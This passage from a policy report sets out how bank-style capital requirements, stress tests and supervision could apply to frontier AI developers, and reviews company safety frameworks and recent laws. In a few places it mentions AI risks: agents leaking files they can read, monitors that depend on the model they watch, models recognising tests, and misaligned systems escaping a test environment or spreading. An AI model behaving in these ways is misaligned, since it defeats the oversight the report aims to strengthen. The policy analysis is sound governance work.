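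Developer D owns only $30bn in total, so it might prefer to give the agent read-only access to the 400,000 new customers. That would bring the minimum back to $10bn in this simple stress test. A real test should still include a smaller charge for those customers, because an agent that can read files can also leak them.

Halting training stops a developer from building a more capable agent while its safeguards are behind, but it doesn't affect the agent already in use. OpenAI has shown that such a halt is practical. In August 2026, it paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*.

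### Adjusting the rule as AI advances

Bank supervisors are stricter with banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. Mehta proposes a similar tier for AI, called systemically important AI institutions. A developer would qualify based on its capabilities, its share of computing power, or the number of other products that depend on it. Major compute providers would also face the strictest standards. Mehta gives no thresholds for these criteria. Dependence may be the easiest to measure, for example by counting the hospitals, banks and power companies that could not work normally if Developer D's models went offline for a day.

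Requirements would also tighten when the whole industry advances quickly. Mehta's capability surge index, which combines growth in total ECAR with capability tests, would work like the credit-to-GDP gap that bank supervisors consult when setting the countercyclical buffer. The supervisor would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide not to follow it. If the supervisor raised the buffer from 25% to 50% in response to a surge, Developer D would need $30bn, everything it owns, to serve 800,000 organisations.

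The index is weak because it measures the speed of progress. If models' time horizon kept doubling at the steady rate that METR reports, the part of the index based on test results would stay level and give no reason to raise the buffer, however capable the models became. Mehta also wants requirements to relax when progress slows, partly because this would make the system more likely to survive changes of government. But slower progress doesn't make existing models safer, so the supervisor should remove only the requirements it added in response to the surge.

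Mehta would base the ordinary requirement on a trailing average over a few weeks to a few quarters, which makes it harder for a developer to lower its requirement by timing a release. But an average lags when a developer grows quickly. Developer D averaged about 577,000 connected organisations over the quarter in which it doubled, so its minimum would be $14.4bn based on that average, compared with $20bn based on its current number.

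Mehta therefore adds forward-looking triggers, which tighten controls immediately if a model crosses a capability threshold that the supervisor declared in advance. Astra would have set off such a trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

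ECAR can still help decide which deployments need the closest examination. Mehta would use standard scoring tables to set a floor under the developer's own figure, like the 72.5% floor under banks' models. If Developer D gives its agent a reach score of 0.05 where the standard table gives 0.8, its own ECAR is 2.25 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest treatment starts in Mehta's example. A floor at 72.5% of the standard figure raises the ECAR to 2.6 × 10²⁶, so the agent still gets the strictest treatment.

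A supervisor that receives reports from every developer can also notice patterns that no single company sees. If the same trick defeats the safeguards of two companies' models in one reporting period, the supervisor can warn the other companies.

Each developer would also need a shutdown plan, which Mehta compares to the plans banks write for their own failure. Developer D's plan would name the people who can order a shutdown, the customers who need a substitute, and the cloud providers that run the agent. Writing the plan could expose hidden dependencies, such as a monitor that relies on the same model it watches. The plan should also cover bankruptcy, when creditors might want to sell the model to the highest bidder. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes a bill introduced in Congress in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require certain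 developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

The largest developers already tie some safeguards to their models' capabilities through policies they write themselves. These policies resemble a bank's internal risk model, except that no supervisor approves the method and no common minimum applies to the result.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained something like a capital buffer. Its tests were supposed to leave room for a model to scale up sixfold before it reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) records that the company's tests in one area were not designed to establish this sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. An outside supervisor would find such a margin even harder to check, which is a reason to base a buffer on things the supervisor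 can count.

The policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. A February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It also turned some safeguards, including a demanding standard for protecting models from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that slowing down while others did not could leave it behind, which would be bad for safety. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

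Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case as a series of claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between the previous report and this one. The changes may be improvements, but a company that sets its own limits can also loosen them when they become inconvenient.

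Outside opinion of the policy is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low. The commentary also relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic has a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with examples of costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

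OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability. Version 2, from April 2025, seems to be the latest published version. In August 2026, with its models approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices match California law and the EU's code of practice.

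JPMorgan likewise replaced its risk model while the bank was over its limit, and the new model halved the reported risk. OpenAI's rewrite looks better so far because the company also tightened its monitoring and paused training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that a model must pass a safety review at each stage, and that the company pauses training or holds the model back if it fails a review.

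Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model, from November to January, and transferred more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. These decisions are evidence that voluntary policies can change what companies do. But each company decided for itself how long to wait, and outsiders can't easily tell whether six weeks was enough.

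Amodei accepts that voluntary commitments are not enough, because one careless company can endanger the public even if the others behave well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the pace of development. The provision most like a capital requirement would prohibit training or deploying a model that crosses a capability threshold unless safety and security have improved to match. That provision would not include the financial half of the rule for Developer D.

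Amodei would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model in research on its successors. Anthropic is starting with 14 days. METR estimates that models' time horizon currently doubles about every 110 days, so the longer wait would give evaluators a useful amount of time but 14 days would give them little.

### What laws and bills require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, give them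 72 hours to report a critical incident, and allow fines of up to $1m for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028.

None of the three appears to require a developer to hold capital, buy insurance or otherwise prove that it could pay for harm. They would still make a capital rule easier to write, because incident reports could supply some of the loss data that the supervisor's stress test lacks.

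The closest proposal to a required holding is a California bill from State Senator Josh Becker. It would make major developers devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The bill would require spending on prevention but create no fund for victims, and developers could meet it partly by relabelling existing work as safety research.

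Federal proposals focus on testing and on the power to stop a model. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports. The American AI Security Act, also bipartisan, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, extendable by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing in September a duty to take reasonable precautions, with compliance that government auditors could check.

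Representative Pramila Jayapal has gone furthest in copying bank regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which is not yet a bill. AI companies would need a public charter, similar to a bank licence, and their executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework does not appear to include a capital ratio like the one banks must meet.

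A capital rule would need a different legal power from the one in Anthropic's draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape posed an imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could act. The government could not use this power against a developer just because it had let its reserve run down. Firm M's supervisor can restrict the firm because its capital is too low, without proving that a disaster is near.

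### Who would enforce the rule

Several officials and executives want an AI version of FINRA, the self-regulator that pressed MF Global to hold more capital. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026, with industry funding and federal oversight, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan that would put the body under the SEC.

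*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how a body like FINRA could oversee AI developers. Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ FLOP would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would not get a vote. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. The staff would test models, including those that developers use only internally, and audit how developers build them. Experts might cost about $1m a year each, so the body would charge compute providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would also keep any one developer from controlling the budget.

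A government supervisor would approve every rule and could write its own if the industry body failed to act. Thomas would build this supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, because the SEC lacks the expertise to assess cyber and biological threats. The supervisor would also handle the most serious penalties, such as suspending a model.

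Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. That is plausible for testing, where a rule may burden one company more than another. Members are much less likely to support enforcement of the amount of money developers must hold, because every member gains from a lower figure. A public agency should therefore set the stress test and the buffer, while the industry body could plant test actions and count connected organisations.

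Appeals can also delay enforcement. MF Global put off a capital demand for about ten weeks, partly by going past FINRA to appeal to the SEC. In Thomas's design, a disputed decision could go to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. At the current rate measured by METR, AI models' time horizon grows by more than half in ten weeks. A developer should therefore have to meet the requirement first and appeal afterwards.

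The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, objects to the idea on constitutional grounds. American courts limit how far the government can delegate its powers to private bodies, so Thomas makes every rule subject to the supervisor's approval. Other critics favour public regulation. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, uses financial history to argue that such bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency whose duties would also include competition and data protection.

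Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same pay and speed but has never done so. This is a good practical argument for letting an industry body do the testing, but it does not show that the body should also decide how much capital its own members must hold.

Any of these bodies would need a statute to enforce binding rules, and passing one may take time. In September the heads of the leading developers signed an accord with President Trump, but it is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new opportunity to pass limits when they take control of Congress next year, possibly with help from some Republicans. It also reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

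### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet because assets must equal debts plus equity. Mehta acknowledges that there is no such equation for capability, so a developer can leave something out and the accounts will still add up. The rule for Developer D reduces this problem by using a trust's assets, a count of customers and the results of planted tests, all of which outsiders can verify. But a count of customers doesn't account for a model that escapes from a test environment, so internal models would need a separate minimum.

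No market continuously prices the harm a developer might cause, either. When investors doubted Bear Stearns, the price of its bonds fell, and the SEC could have acted on that warning. Anthropic now has a share price, but shareholders bear only part of the damage from an accident. If Developer D doubled its customers, the extra revenue might raise its share price even though its exposure had also doubled. An insurance premium would be a more useful signal because the insurer pays for harm to others, though only up to the policy limit.

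In a financial panic, a central bank can lend to firms that have run out of cash, but Mehta points out that nothing equivalent can stop a misaligned system once it has spread. This seriously limits what a reserve can do, so most of the effort should go into monitoring, isolation and rehearsed shutdowns. The reserve is for the smaller accidents that those measures fail to prevent.

AI also changes faster than supervisors usually work. Credit booms build up over years, while a developer can release a more capable model within weeks. Requiring developers to have the money in place before they expand a deployment solves much of the problem for planned growth. Forward-looking triggers help with sudden jumps in capability, but only if someone tests for the right capability before the model is in use.

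Precise figures may also create false confidence. Mehta replies that pilot exercises would correct the metrics. That is a reasonable defence of a trial but a weaker one of a binding rule. SEC staff treated Bear Stearns's 10% capital ratio as a reason not to ask for more capital, and an AI supervisor could make the same mistake with Developer D's $12.5bn. The law should therefore let the supervisor demand more even from a developer that meets the formula, and forbid developers from advertising compliance as proof of safety.

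Large developers may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The stress test is fairly neutral between large and small developers. A start-up with 4,000 connected organisations would need $125m including the buffer, one-hundredth of Developer D's amount. But planting 149 harmful actions costs about the same at either company, and start-ups usually pay more to raise capital. Mehta suggests lighter requirements for less capable models, free compliance software, and grants for academic and non-profit developers. Exempting a small company with a highly dangerous model would go too far. It would be better to fund its testing with public money.

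The government could also misuse the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Whether or not that decision was justified, an official who can raise a developer's requirement or halt its training could use that threat to punish a company for its politics or make it cooperate with surveillance. Mehta considers this a major weakness of any central supervisor, including the one Mehta proposes. The suggested protections include strict limits on how officials may use the data, an oversight board with members from developers and civil society, court review, and laws that expire unless Congress renews them.

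Court review can delay enforcement, since a judge may need weeks to understand a technical dispute. As a compromise, the supervisor could halt a deployment immediately, but the order would lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. Developer D would lose some revenue if the order was mistaken, but the government could not keep the company's models offline for weeks without defending the decision in public.
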